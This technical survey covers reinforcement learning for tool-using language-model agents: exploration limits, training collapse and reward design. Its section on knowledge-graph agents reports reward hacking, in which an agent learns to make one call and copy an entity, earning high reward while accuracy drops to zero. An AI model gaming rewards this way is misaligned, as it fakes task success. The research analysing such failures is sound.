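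With only eight samples per point, this measure can miss rare actions. It also counts useless alternatives, so a higher score does not by itself mean an agent is exploring well.

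## Does an agent that always calls tools still explore?

An agent that always calls tools can still explore, but only different ways of using them. Once it has nearly stopped answering in text, training rarely tests whether a text answer would now do better. Frequent calls don't guarantee variety either. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for using a zoom tool called it about three times as often as an agent trained without that reward, but its views of each image overlapped just as much.

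### Trying new behaviour and finding new information

An agent's "exploration" can mean trying different behaviours during training, or gathering information from the environment during a single task, for example by opening files or searching the web.

An agent's behaviour can become less varied while the agent gathers more information. Suppose a coding agent sometimes writes a fix straight away and sometimes reads the relevant files first. If training leaves it always reading the files first, it tries fewer behaviours but learns more about each task.

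Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, give a formal account of information gathering. Each task has a hidden fact $s^*$, such as a patient's diagnosis, and the agent has to find it out by acting. The account separates choosing actions that reveal something (action selection) from making use of what they reveal (belief tracking). To measure action selection alone, it imagines an ideal reasoner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule while the agent's own policy picks the actions:

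$$I_{\text{AS}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\bar b_H(s^*) - \bar b_0(s^*)\,\big]$$

Here $\bar b_0(s^*)$ is the probability the ideal reasoner assigns to the truth at the start, and $\bar b_H(s^*)$ is the probability it assigns after $H$ turns. The formula does not include the number of calls. An agent that runs the same search ten times and gets the same results gains nothing from the last nine.

### What a group of eight can miss

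GRPO can compare text answers with tool calls on a question only if the group of rollouts for that question contains both. If a fraction $q$ of rollouts are text answers with no tool calls, a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one text answer with probability $1-(1-q)^G$. If a fraction $D$ of text answers are correct, the group contains at least one correct text answer, which training could reinforce, with probability $1-(1-qD)^G$. The table uses $G=8$ and assumes $D=0.5$.

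| Tool-use rate | Groups with a tool-free rollout | Groups with a correct tool-free rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.2% | 57.0% |
| 90% | 57.0% | 33.7% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

When all eight rollouts in a group call a tool, their advantages add up to zero, so the credit and blame for deciding to call a tool roughly cancel out. The agent can still learn from the group how to make better calls. Suppose text answers to a question would succeed 90% of the time and rollouts with tools 60%. At a tool-use rate of 99%, more than nine groups in ten contain no text answers. Almost all of these groups help improve the tool calls, but they provide no evidence that text works better, so the agent may never learn that it does.

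Tool-free rollouts disappear gradually. In a batch of 512 questions, about 40 groups would include a tool-free rollout at a tool-use rate of 99%, and about four would at 99.9%. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, training on those few groups can affect its behaviour on the other questions. Larger groups would not help much if the total number of rollouts stayed the same, since the number of tool-free rollouts would not change.

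These figures also assume the same tool-use rate on every question. An agent that averages 99% might answer a few questions in text half the time and always call a tool on the rest. It would then keep learning about text answers on those few questions, which may not be the ones where text would help most.

In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning*, Kang, Diao and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to agents that seldom call tools. They trained Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a family of vision-language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, to use Python, web search and image zoom, with a reward for correct answers. About 27% of rollouts used a tool at first, and the rate stayed between 20% and 35%. On about 40% of the questions where the agent tried a tool, every rollout with a tool failed, compared with about 25% for text answers.

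Kang and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that using tools is harder than reasoning alone. But part of the difference probably arises because so few rollouts used a tool. If every rollout had a one-in-three chance of success, two rollouts would both fail 44% of the time, while six would all fail only 9% of the time. A rare behaviour can therefore look worse than it is because it has so few chances to succeed during training.

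An agent with several tools can stop using them one at a time. A tool that the agent picks in 2% of rollouts is missing from 89% of groups of six rollouts. *CARE-3D* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, adds two rollouts to every six ordinary ones and requires the added rollouts to use tools that were underused in the first six. *RC-GRPO* (2026) identifies a similar problem at the start of training. If a model has become too certain from imitating examples, its rollouts are so similar that GRPO has little to compare.

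Zou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as a telephone-support agent that could either repair a fault with its own tools or talk the customer through the repair. Talking the customer through it worked early in training, so the agent did this more and used its own tools less. Around step 60, the customer made the repair in most of the agent's successful tasks, and the agent still struggled with tasks that required its own tools.

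### Five ways to train one agent

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether more tool use means more exploration. They trained Mini-o3, the image-reading agent with a zoom tool, in five ways on the same 1,200 questions about three-dimensional space, such as which of two objects is higher up. The training method, a GRPO variant called DAPO, ignored rollouts that exceeded the turn limit instead of counting them as failures, so it did not automatically penalize long rollouts with many calls.

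Two of the five versions used entropy control, which adds a reward for varied output whenever the policy becomes too certain. The weight on this reward at step $t$ was

$$\lambda_t = 0.03 \times \max(0.9 - H_t,\ 0)$$

where $H_t$ is the average entropy per token. The weight is zero while entropy is above 0.9 and grows as entropy falls below it. The researchers had first tried fixed weights, but small ones had no effect, and large ones led to mixed languages and endless repetition.

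The table shows accuracy on 3DSRBench, a test of 5,250 multiple-choice questions, averaged over eight answers per question. Mini-o3 scored 54.5% before this training.

| Training | Tool-use rate, start → end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 20% → 2% | 59.2% |
| Same reward, tools banned | 0% → 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 20% → 100% | 59.9% |
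| Entropy control | 20% → 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy control, tools banned | 0% → 0% | 57.8% |

The agent with the bonus used the tool in every rollout but scored only 0.7 points more than the agent that had nearly stopped using it. Another reward encouraged tool use on questions where the agent rarely tried it. This raised tool use to nearly 100% within 20 steps, with similarly small gains. The agent with entropy control scored highest even though it rarely used the tool by the end.

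To compare where the agents looked, Kim and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts per training question from the step-40 version of each agent. They measured the overlap between two crops as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The average overlap was 0.554 after plain training and 0.557 with the tool bonus, so the agent with the bonus called the tool about three times as often without looking at a wider range of places. With entropy control, the average was 0.494.

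These averages are equivalent to shifting a square crop sideways by about 29% of its width without entropy control and 34% with it. The agent with entropy control looked around somewhat more, but its crops still overlapped heavily. Its crops were about as relevant to the question as those of the other agents, as measured by a model that scores how well an image matches text.

The agents' reasoning before each crop also differed across training methods. The researchers measured its variety by the share of short word sequences that were distinct. This share fell steadily under plain training and with the bonus, as the agents settled into stock phrases. It stayed higher with entropy control, even though the reasoning grew longer and longer texts usually repeat more phrases. But entropy control directly rewards less predictable wording, so varied phrases are weak evidence of varied ideas. The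 crops are better evidence because they determine what the agent sees.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Kim and colleagues then tested the agents on CV-Bench-3D, a set of 1,200 questions about depth and distance. Mini-o3 scored 77.6% before training on spatial questions. It scored 76.7% after plain training, 74.5% with the tool bonus and 78.8% with entropy control.

The improvement with entropy control is about 14 questions, which is within the range of chance. Entropy control may have prevented some of the damage from narrow training, but all four scores are still below the 82.9% reported for Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the general model that Mini-o3 was built from and that had no special training in tool use.

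The researchers found similar changes in tool use with OpenThinkIMG, which has several image tools, on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. Tool use fell under plain training and with entropy control, but with the bonus it rose until almost every rollout used a tool. Accuracy was 46.34% with plain training, 47.23% with the bonus and 48.78% with entropy control.

The order is the same as in the main experiment, but the differences are small. The scores match 209, 213 and 220 correct answers out of 451, the size of the dataset's standard test set. The medical results are therefore good evidence for the pattern in tool use but much weaker evidence that entropy control helps.

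### Did early tool use act as scaffolding?

Kim and colleagues use "scaffolding" to mean the lasting benefit they attribute to early tool calls. Their best evidence for it is that entropy control raised accuracy by 3.7 points when the agent had tools and lowered it by 0.3 points when it did not. If the gain came from varied wording alone, entropy control should have helped in both cases.

The few remaining tool calls cannot easily explain this result. The agent with entropy control scored 5.1 points higher than the version without tools, but by the end of training it used the tool in only 3% of rollouts. If it used the tool about as often on the test, those calls could have added at most 3 points, even if every one corrected a wrong answer.

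The comparison under plain training is less convincing. Tool access added 1.1 points, but the agent still called the tool in about 2% of rollouts. If a little over half of those calls turned a wrong answer into a right one, they could explain the whole difference without any lasting benefit from earlier calls.

The researchers also tried switching entropy control off after 60 steps, and the agent still reached 62.5%. This shows that the agent did not need entropy control towards the end of training. It does not isolate the effect of early tool use, because entropy control was on for 60 of the roughly 100 training steps.

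Kim and colleagues report one score for each training method and no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much these scores would vary if the experiment were repeated. In experiments by Hu and colleagues with a similar model, accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point between runs. Differences of 0.7 or 1.1 points could easily be due to chance, while a difference of 3.7 points would be harder to explain this way.

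The 62.9% was also the agent's best score on 3DSRBench during training. Choosing the best checkpoint using the same questions used to report the result tends to inflate the score, especially if accuracy fluctuates a lot. The researchers stopped at about 100 steps partly because accuracy had begun to oscillate.

The language model that identified the agent's choice in each response is a smaller source of error. In a human check of 384 responses, it was wrong on 2.3% after plain training, 6.25% with the bonus and 5.47% with entropy control. These errors can raise or lower a score, so they probably do not explain the main gain, but they make the smaller differences even less certain.

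In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no lasting benefit from practice with a similar tool. They trained two vision-language models with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, once with a zoom tool and once without. They then tested the models without tools on six sets of questions, mostly about fine detail in large images.

| Model | Tool-off accuracy after training with the tool | Tool-off accuracy after training without it |
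|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 68.1% | 67.8% |

Of the two models that had practised with the zoom tool, one scored slightly lower than its counterpart that had not and the other slightly higher, so there is little sign that early zooming taught the models to see better without the tool. Ma and colleagues also estimate that improvements in answering without tools account for more than 70% of the overall change in performance during training, which means that most of what the models learned did not depend on having the tool.

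These results cast doubt on scaffolding under plain training, where Kim and colleagues found only a 1.1-point difference. They are weaker evidence about the larger difference with entropy control, because Ma and colleagues did not test entropy control. The tasks also differ, and finding a small object may teach a model less about the rest of an image than working out how several objects relate. Scaffolding remains a plausible explanation for one large result. That result still needs to be confirmed with repeated runs and a tool-off test of the final agents.

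### Can rollouts become alike while calls continue?

Kim and colleagues' agents explored narrowly at both extremes of tool use. *E3-TIR* (2026) found a similar loss of variety in agents that kept calling tools at a moderate rate. Guo, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to use Python for mathematics and a search engine for factual questions. One version imitated about 52,000 example rollouts before reinforcement learning, while another did reinforcement learning with almost no examples.

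To compare variety, the researchers converted the agents' reasoning into vectors, with similar passages close together, and counted clusters of similar rollouts. Late in training, the agent that had imitated examples produced clearly fewer clusters than the agent trained with almost no examples did at the same step. Its entropy also fell sharply, yet it still averaged 1.82 calls per question, compared with 2.52 for the other agent.

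A low cluster count could mean that the rollouts had become alike or that they were widely scattered, because the clustering method leaves out isolated points. The fall in entropy makes the first explanation more likely.

In this comparison, the agent that had imitated examples was less varied but slightly more accurate, averaging 44.2% over ten tests against 43.2% for the more varied agent. The same order held for two larger models. This doesn't show that the loss of variety was harmless, because the examples may have taught useful skills that made up for it.

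The agent with more varied rollouts had a different weakness. It tended to call tools with little reasoning beforehand, which Guo and colleagues call "react mode." In the 3-billion-parameter model, their measure of this tendency was 7.9 without the examples and 6.1 with them. The difference was much smaller in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at 7.9 and 7.7.

### More calls and more solved tasks

Software tasks give the clearest case of an agent that relies on tools throughout and does more within each task after training. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe OpenThoughts-Agent, an open project on training data for agents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had already been trained to imitate example rollouts, on short programming problems. The reward depended only on whether the code passed its tests, and there was no entropy bonus. Their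 method, RLOO, compares the reward of each of eight rollouts with the average reward of the other seven.

Almost all of the agent's tool calls were shell commands, which it could use to read files, change code and run tests. The tasks required such commands, so the agent lost nothing by giving up on text answers. It had little left to learn from choosing between a tool and text, but it could still vary what it did with the shell.

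The researchers tested the agent on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs to fix in real software, with three attempts at each task. After reinforcement learning, the average number of tool calls per attempt rose from 31.3 to 40.9, and the agent corrected itself more often. It solved 18 tasks it had failed before and failed only one it had previously solved.

The success rate over all attempts rose from 19% to 33%, but among attempts that finished without an error or a timeout, it fell from 65% to 54%. The share of attempts that finished must therefore have roughly doubled, from 29% to 61%. The overall gain came from finishing more attempts, including harder ones that the agent had previously failed to complete. The extra tool calls may have helped the agent finish, but they could also have resulted from attempts lasting longer.

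The gain itself is unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate evaluation on the same 100 tasks, three similar training runs scored between 31.3% and 35.7%, compared with 23.7% before reinforcement learning.

An agent can make more calls without exploring more widely, and Raoof and colleagues did not measure how much new information each call produced. The share of calls that caused errors rose slightly, from 31.6% to 35.8%. A language model compared 30 pairs of attempts, rated the trained agent's attempt better in 25 of them, and identified a different approach to the problem in 47% of the pairs. This comparison suggests, though only indirectly, that the agent did more than repeat its old commands.

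The same team also used the same method to train the model on freelance-style tasks, and the model's behaviour changed in the opposite direction.

| Change during reinforcement learning | Programming problems | Freelance-style tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per attempt | +31% | −8% |
| Turns per attempt | +32% | −11% |
| Phrases of self-correction | +81% | −59% |
| Average training reward | 0.47 → 0.51, then about 0.13 | 0.54 → 0.73 |

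The agent trained on freelance-style tasks also improved, from 17.3% to 22.4% on a test of financial research. In one example, the original agent used 113 turns and 55 tool calls, while the trained agent needed 12 turns and six calls. Depending on the task, an agent can improve by investigating more or by cutting unproductive calls.

During training on the programming problems, the reward eventually fell to about 0.13, and around 80% of attempts ran out of time. The agent wrote much longer reasoning and took more turns, but made fewer tool calls. Raoof and colleagues tested a checkpoint from before this collapse, which they attribute to the same pressure to explore that had produced the gains. Their measurements show that the attempts became too long, but not whether the agent was still trying anything new.

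### Why calls can stop bringing in new information

Zou and colleagues directly measured whether agents gathered more information from their environment during training. In MediQ, one of their tests, an agent questions a simulated patient and then answers a medical question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward for the correct final answer and counted how many new clinical facts it obtained per turn. The reward rose, but the number of new facts per turn levelled off or fell.

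The agent still asked questions, but it also came to depend less on the answers. When the researchers replaced every reply from the patient with "Unknown", the untrained model's accuracy fell 10.75 points, from 41.25% to 30.50%. The trained agent's accuracy fell 5.5 points, from 61.00% to 55.50%. The trained agent was also more likely to stick to its initial judgement. Some of this could be reasonable, because a better model may work out more from the opening description.

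Zou and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in how outcome rewards assign credit. A good question raises the reward only if the agent uses the answer, so when the agent ignores answers, training doesn't favor good questions over useless ones. But an agent that asks useless questions also gets little practice in using answers. The researchers call this trap "information self-locking".

They derive limits on how quickly an agent in this state can escape. Let $I$ be the quality of its action selection and $C$ the quality of its belief tracking. For a small update with learning rate $\eta$, and under several assumptions about the task and the model, the improvements satisfy approximately

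$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta_I$ and $\beta_C$ are positive constants that depend on the problem. If the agent makes little use of what it learns, $C$ is small, so its choice of actions can improve only slowly. If both $I$ and $C$ are small, both improve slowly. The limits do not rule out an escape, but they explain why it might take many updates.

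In an experiment that supports this account, the agent had to infer a user's preferences by asking for comparisons between items. Its success rate was 18.3% with ordinary training, 32.0% with extra credit for informative questions, and 80.3% with extra credit for both informative questions and better use of the answers. With ordinary training, the agent had therefore been missing information that it could have obtained and used.

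Models with image tools can also fail in both parts of the process. Ma and colleagues examined 99 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct got wrong without tools both before and after training, and also got wrong after training when it called the zoom tool. In 52 cases it cropped the wrong part of the image, and in another 37 it answered wrongly even though the crop contained enough evidence.

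## How can confident tool calling break down?

An agent that calls a tool on nearly every task may keep working for hundreds of training steps, or its output may turn into malformed calls, empty turns or random text. Constant tool use doesn't seem to cause this breakdown by itself. In the runs researchers have examined most closely, either training made correct actions less likely or the reward favoured calls that didn't help answer the question.

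### From valid calls to empty ones

Hao and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO on 300 questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each question was a conversation with several requests, such as booking a flight and then retrieving the invoice. A third of the questions gave the agent everything it needed, a third left out a necessary tool, and a third left out a necessary detail. A rollout earned 1 if it left the simulated systems in the right state and made the necessary calls, and 0 otherwise.

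The researchers sorted the models' turns into four states:

- A healthy tool call has an opening marker, a valid request and a closing marker.
- A healthy response is ordinary text without any tool markers.
- Polluted text has markers in the wrong places, such as a sentence that ends by opening a tool call.
- A collapsed turn has no content. Typically, the model opens a tool call and immediately ends its turn.

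Early in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept its calls and its text separate. Fragments of the call format then appeared in its text, and eventually collapsed turns dominated. Hao and colleagues trace this to the control tokens that mark calls and turns. Training raised the probability of these tokens so much that they displaced the content that belonged between them.

This explanation is based on counts of the four states during training. The researchers didn't hold the control tokens' probabilities down to see whether the collapse would still happen, so the rise in those probabilities could be an effect of some other problem.

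The reward also gave GRPO little to learn from. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of the test questions. If every training rollout had that same chance of success, about three quarters of groups of eight would contain no successes. After the collapse, almost every rollout fails, so the reward can do little to restore valid calls. Reward dropped suddenly during the collapse, which suggests that empty turns did not earn reward.

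### Can correct examples prevent the collapse?

Hao and colleagues tried several ways of combining reinforcement learning with correct examples. The table shows the average share of questions solved at the end of training, across four types of question.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| GRPO alone | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| GRPO with one correct solution in each group of eight | 1.5% | 0.0% |
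| GRPO with hints for two rollouts in each group of eight | 0.0% | 0.75% |
| SFT on correct solutions, then reinforcement learning | 17.25% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alternating with SFT on correct solutions | 20.0% | 23.25% |
| The same, with written analyses of the model's mistakes | 25.75% | 19.5% |

Putting correct solutions or hints into the GRPO groups did not prevent the collapse. The researchers suggest that the model would rarely have written these rollouts itself, so learning from them changed its output too quickly.

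Alternating between reinforcement learning and imitation worked much better. Between rounds of 50 or more reinforcement learning steps, the model imitated correct solutions to questions on which all its rollouts had failed. In the last version, it also learned from analyses of its mistakes written by GPT-5 mini.

But imitation may account for most of the gain. Qwen3-1.7B reached 20.0% with SFT alone. Alternating SFT with reinforcement learning raised that by 3.25 points in one version and lowered it by half a point in the other.

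### Does the ability to use tools survive?

A model that writes only empty calls may have lost the ability to use tools, or it may fail only in the format it used during training. To find out which, Hao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ACEBench, a benchmark with unfamiliar tools and tasks. They ran the model once in the training format and once with ACEBench's own template for writing calls.

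| Training | New tasks, training format | New tasks, other format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 26.00 |
| GRPO alone | 0.0 | 24.75 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 6.5 | 0.00 |
| Alternating with SFT on correct solutions | 21.6 | 8.75 |
| The same, with analyses of mistakes | 25.8 | 12.00 |

After GRPO, the model scored zero in the training format but did almost as well as the untrained model in the other format. It had therefore kept most of its ability to choose simple tool calls, and the failure was specific to the training format.

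The test is much less informative about longer tasks. Every model, including the untrained one, scored zero on multi-turn tasks in the other format, so this part of the test could not have detected a loss. There is also no sign that GRPO had taught the model something useful that was hidden by the collapse, because the GRPO-trained model scored slightly lower in the other format than the untrained model.

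The remedies had a different drawback. Models trained by alternating between reinforcement learning and SFT worked in the training format, but in the other format they scored less than half as high as the collapsed model. They seem to have learned to write calls in only one format, which would be a problem for an agent that has to use different software.

### Why do correct actions become less likely?

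Search agents break down in a similar way, which Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in more detail in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 or 7 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and rewarded correct answers. With standard GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 steps.

The first sign of trouble was that the probability of correct rollouts stayed flat and then fell, when updates should have raised it. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement. In one run, the probability fell slowly between steps 60 and 120, while reward was still rising. After about step 120, it fell sharply, the gradients grew rapidly and training collapsed.

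The cause they propose is the interference that can also make entropy erupt, in which discouraging a failed rollout makes a similar successful one less likely. In simplified form, the overlap between the gradients of rollouts $i$ and $j$ is

$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle \approx \sum_{k,l} \langle e_k - \pi_k,\; e_l - \pi_l \rangle \, \langle h_k, h_l \rangle$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens of one rollout and $l$ over those of the other. The vector $h$ is the model's internal representation just before a token, $\pi$ is its predicted probabilities, and $e$ has a 1 for the token that the rollout contains and 0 for all others.

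The first factor compares the model's prediction errors. The error is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01, so unlikely tokens in failed rollouts can have a large effect. The second factor is large when the model represents the two rollouts similarly.

One pair of rollouts shows how similar successful and failed rollouts can be. Asked who won Australia's National Rugby League final in 2015, the agent ran almost the same search in both and retrieved mostly the same evidence. It answered "North Queensland Cowboys" in one rollout and "North Queensland" in the other. Only the first answer matched the reference exactly, so GRPO discouraged a good search in the second rollout.

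As the agent improved, it became common for the first search in a failed rollout to retrieve the same documents as a search in a successful one. By step 140, this happened in about 60% of failed rollouts. The probability of the first search also fell faster than that of the next action.

The decline can reinforce itself because, as the model becomes less certain, it writes more unlikely tokens, which produce larger errors and stronger interference. To measure this, Deng and colleagues applied one GRPO update for each question to saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, resetting the model before the next question. During the accelerated phase, the update lowered the probability of correct rollouts for more than half of the sampled questions.

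### A penalty for falling probabilities

Deng and colleagues' remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an update makes a worthwhile action less likely. For each token $k$, let $d_k = \ln \pi_{\text{old}} - \ln \pi_{\text{new}}$ be the amount by which its log-probability has fallen. The penalty is

$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{\text{actions}} \mathbf{1}\Big[\sum_k d_k > 0\Big] \sum_k \max(0, d_k)$$

where $N$ is the total number of tokens. The term in square brackets switches the penalty on only if the action as a whole has become less likely, and the last sum counts only the tokens responsible. The penalty covers rollouts with a zero or positive advantage, so GRPO can still discourage failures.

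With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training without the penalty collapsed at around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it for at least 500 steps. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 31.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 35.0% | 48.0% |
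| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 48.3% |

The GRPO scores come from the best checkpoint before each collapse in earlier published runs, so some of the gain probably comes from being able to train for longer.

### Do the remedies reveal the cause?

*Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with its own training data and search system. It also tested a remedy from *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which discards any rollout containing a turn with neither a complete program nor a final answer. The table shows when each run collapsed, with the planned training length in brackets.

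| Model | Standard GRPO | SimpleTIR | LLDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 (205) | 65 (205) | No collapse |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 292 (410) | 310 (410) | No usable checkpoint |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40 (205) | 54 (205) | No collapse |

LLDS prevented collapse in two of the three models. It failed on Qwen2.5-3B, which is surprising because Deng and colleagues had trained that model successfully. The failure suggests that whether LLDS works depends on details of the set-up.

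SimpleTIR delayed the collapse only slightly. It had worked much better on mathematics with Python, where training stayed stable and Qwen2.5-7B reached 50.5% on AIME 2024. Xue and colleagues regard empty turns as a symptom. They argue that tool outputs differ from the text the model learned from, so its next tokens become less predictable and it sometimes ends a turn too early. Discarding rollouts with empty turns may come too late if the agent is already losing good searches in rollouts that look normal.

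Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to an excess of negative advantages. They estimate that 44% of the intermediate steps that GRPO penalised in Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct, because every document retrieved in those steps also appeared in a successful rollout. As training continued, the output became a mix of letters and symbols, then endless repetition, often of the marker that opens a reasoning passage. Successful and failed rollouts both begin with that marker, so it receives conflicting signals.

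Their own method weakens the penalty on searches that found useful documents and strengthens the reward for correct final answers until it balances the penalty for wrong ones. It also puts the reasoning marker in the prompt, so training no longer changes the marker's probability. None of the three models collapsed, and the 7-billion-parameter model had an average score of 56.7, compared with 49.2 with standard GRPO and 54.7 with LLDS.

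*Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation. GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The researchers found that these ratios fell towards zero late in training. This weakens the signal from good tokens that have become unlikely, so the agent can't relearn them.

This effect can occur in the same run as the growing gradients that Deng and colleagues observed, although the two seem to conflict. GRPO's clipping does not cap the ratio for a token in a failed rollout. If such a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, its ratio is 100, and the gradient can become very large. A good token whose probability has fallen is barely reinforced.

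The two remedies are too similar to show which explanation is right. Li, Chen and colleagues penalise any fall in the log-probability of a token from a rollout with a positive advantage. LLDS applies the same penalty, but only if the whole action has become less likely, and it also protects rollouts with zero advantage. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the two methods reached 44.2% and 44.1%. Their success supports the general idea that GRPO suppresses good actions, but it doesn't support either account of how this leads to collapse.

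### Can calls get worse while tool use stays steady?

The 3-billion-parameter agent in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* declined more slowly. Its tool-use rate held steady, but its programs failed more often. Its accuracy rose and then fell below that of a model trained without tools.

The paper explains this by adding up the credit that GRPO gives to all the tokens in tool calls. In the version of GRPO it studies, each rollout's reward counts once for every turn. For a group with both correct and wrong rollouts, the total credit for tool calls is then

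$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,(\bar m^{+} - \bar m^{-})$$

where $M$ is the number of turns, $N$ the number of tokens and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The terms $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong rollouts. The credit is negative whenever wrong rollouts contain more of these tokens per turn, even if most rollouts are correct.

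For example, suppose five correct rollouts have two turns each, with 20 tool-call tokens per turn, and three wrong rollouts have four turns each, with 30 tool-call tokens per turn. The advantage is about +1.10 for a correct rollout and −0.91 for a wrong one. Tool-call tokens receive +219 in total from the correct rollouts and −329 from the wrong ones. The update therefore discourages tool calls overall, even though five of the eight rollouts succeeded.

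Failed calls make this worse, because the agent tends to try again. If the final answer is wrong, GRPO penalises the repaired program along with the broken one. Long rollouts also contribute more tokens to the average, and this extra weight turned the total credit for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

Negative credit for tool calls does not always make them less frequent. Most tokens in a call belong to the program, so the update can make working code less likely while barely changing the probability of the marker that opens the call. When nearly every rollout uses the tool, the group also contains few text answers for GRPO to reinforce instead.

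The paper's remedy raises the average credit for tool-call tokens to zero whenever it would be negative. Removing this part of the method lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter agent's average accuracy from 33.2% to 30.3%. The drop supports the explanation only indirectly, because models of that size tended to stop using Python under the older method rather than keep calling it badly.

### When one call satisfies the reward

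An agent can also earn reward for a useless pattern of tool calls. In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using Freebase, a database of facts about people, places and other entities. The agent could make up to five calls, using four commands that list an entity's relations or the entities linked to it. For example, it might look up a film's director and then the director's place of birth.

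One of their rewards combined three scores:

$$r = 0.25\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.50\,r_{\text{variety}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{retrieval}}$$

The first measures whether the answer is correct, and the second counts how many different commands the agent used. The third is the share of calls that returned an entity appearing in the agent's answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

This reward seemed to work for 250 steps. The share of questions that the agent answered correctly with an entity from the database rose from 3.8% to 9.6%, and overall accuracy rose slightly to 39.5%. By step 300, accuracy had fallen to zero, the average number of calls had dropped from three to one, and the correct answer appeared anywhere in the agent's output on only 12% of questions. The same collapse happened in all four runs with different random seeds.

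Sun and Kazakov think the agent had learned to make one call, copy an entity from the result and stop. This scores 1 on retrieval even if the answer is wrong, while an agent that makes three calls and gets the entity in its answer only from the last one scores one third. The total reward was highest at step 300, after accuracy had reached zero. In the collapse that Hao and colleagues observed, by contrast, reward fell along with performance.

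### Did the form of the tool's feedback matter?

Sun and Kazakov suggest that agents find this database hard to learn partly because a failed query returns an empty list, which doesn't show whether the agent chose the wrong entity, the wrong relation or both. A failed Python program produces an error message that often identifies the faulty line.

They describe this silent failure as one of four obstacles. The others are codes that have little meaning for a language model, the need to carry them accurately from one call to the next, and the model's lack of earlier practice with the database. Without special training, GPT-4o produced output that contained the correct answer to only 6.2% of 500 questions.

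The researchers tested the effect of silent failure by replacing empty lists with messages that distinguished a missing entity from an unavailable relation. With a reward that gave no credit for copying, the best accuracy on 200 questions rose from 34.0% to 37.0% in one run and to 36.5% in another. That is only five or six more correct answers, so the gain could be due to chance.

With the reward for copying, the messages did not prevent the collapse. Accuracy reached zero by step 150 in both runs. Sun and Kazakov point out that the messages also gave the agent more text to copy.

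Changing the reward worked better. When the agent had to make at least two different calls with non-empty results before it could earn the retrieval score, it kept making three calls per question and didn't collapse in any of three runs of 300, 350 and 400 steps. The form of the feedback may affect how easily an agent learns to use a tool, but in this experiment the collapse depended on what the reward allowed.

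### Does constant calling cause the breakdown?

Sun and Kazakov's other runs show that an agent can call a tool all the time without breaking down. The table compares rewards for the same model and database.

| Reward or training | Accuracy | Calls per question | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0% | 0–1 | No answers in a valid format |
| Correct answers, valid calls and relevant queries | 32.5% at step 500 | 1.0 | Agent called the tool but almost never used the result |
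| Variety of commands and non-empty results | 32.2% at step 100, near 0% by step 250 | 2.3 at step 100 | Calls drifted into the reasoning and stopped working |
| The same, with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model | 38.4% at step 400 | 3.0 | Stable |
| Variety of commands, after SFT on the agent's own successful rollouts | 40.0% at step 500 | 3.0 | Stable |

The second agent is an extreme example of useless tool calls. It always used a command that never returned an empty list, yet only one of its 3,531 test answers was correct and contained an entity from the database. Removing the tool did not lower the share of questions it could solve in 16 attempts. But its answers remained readable and about a third were correct, so an agent can make useless tool calls without its output breaking down.

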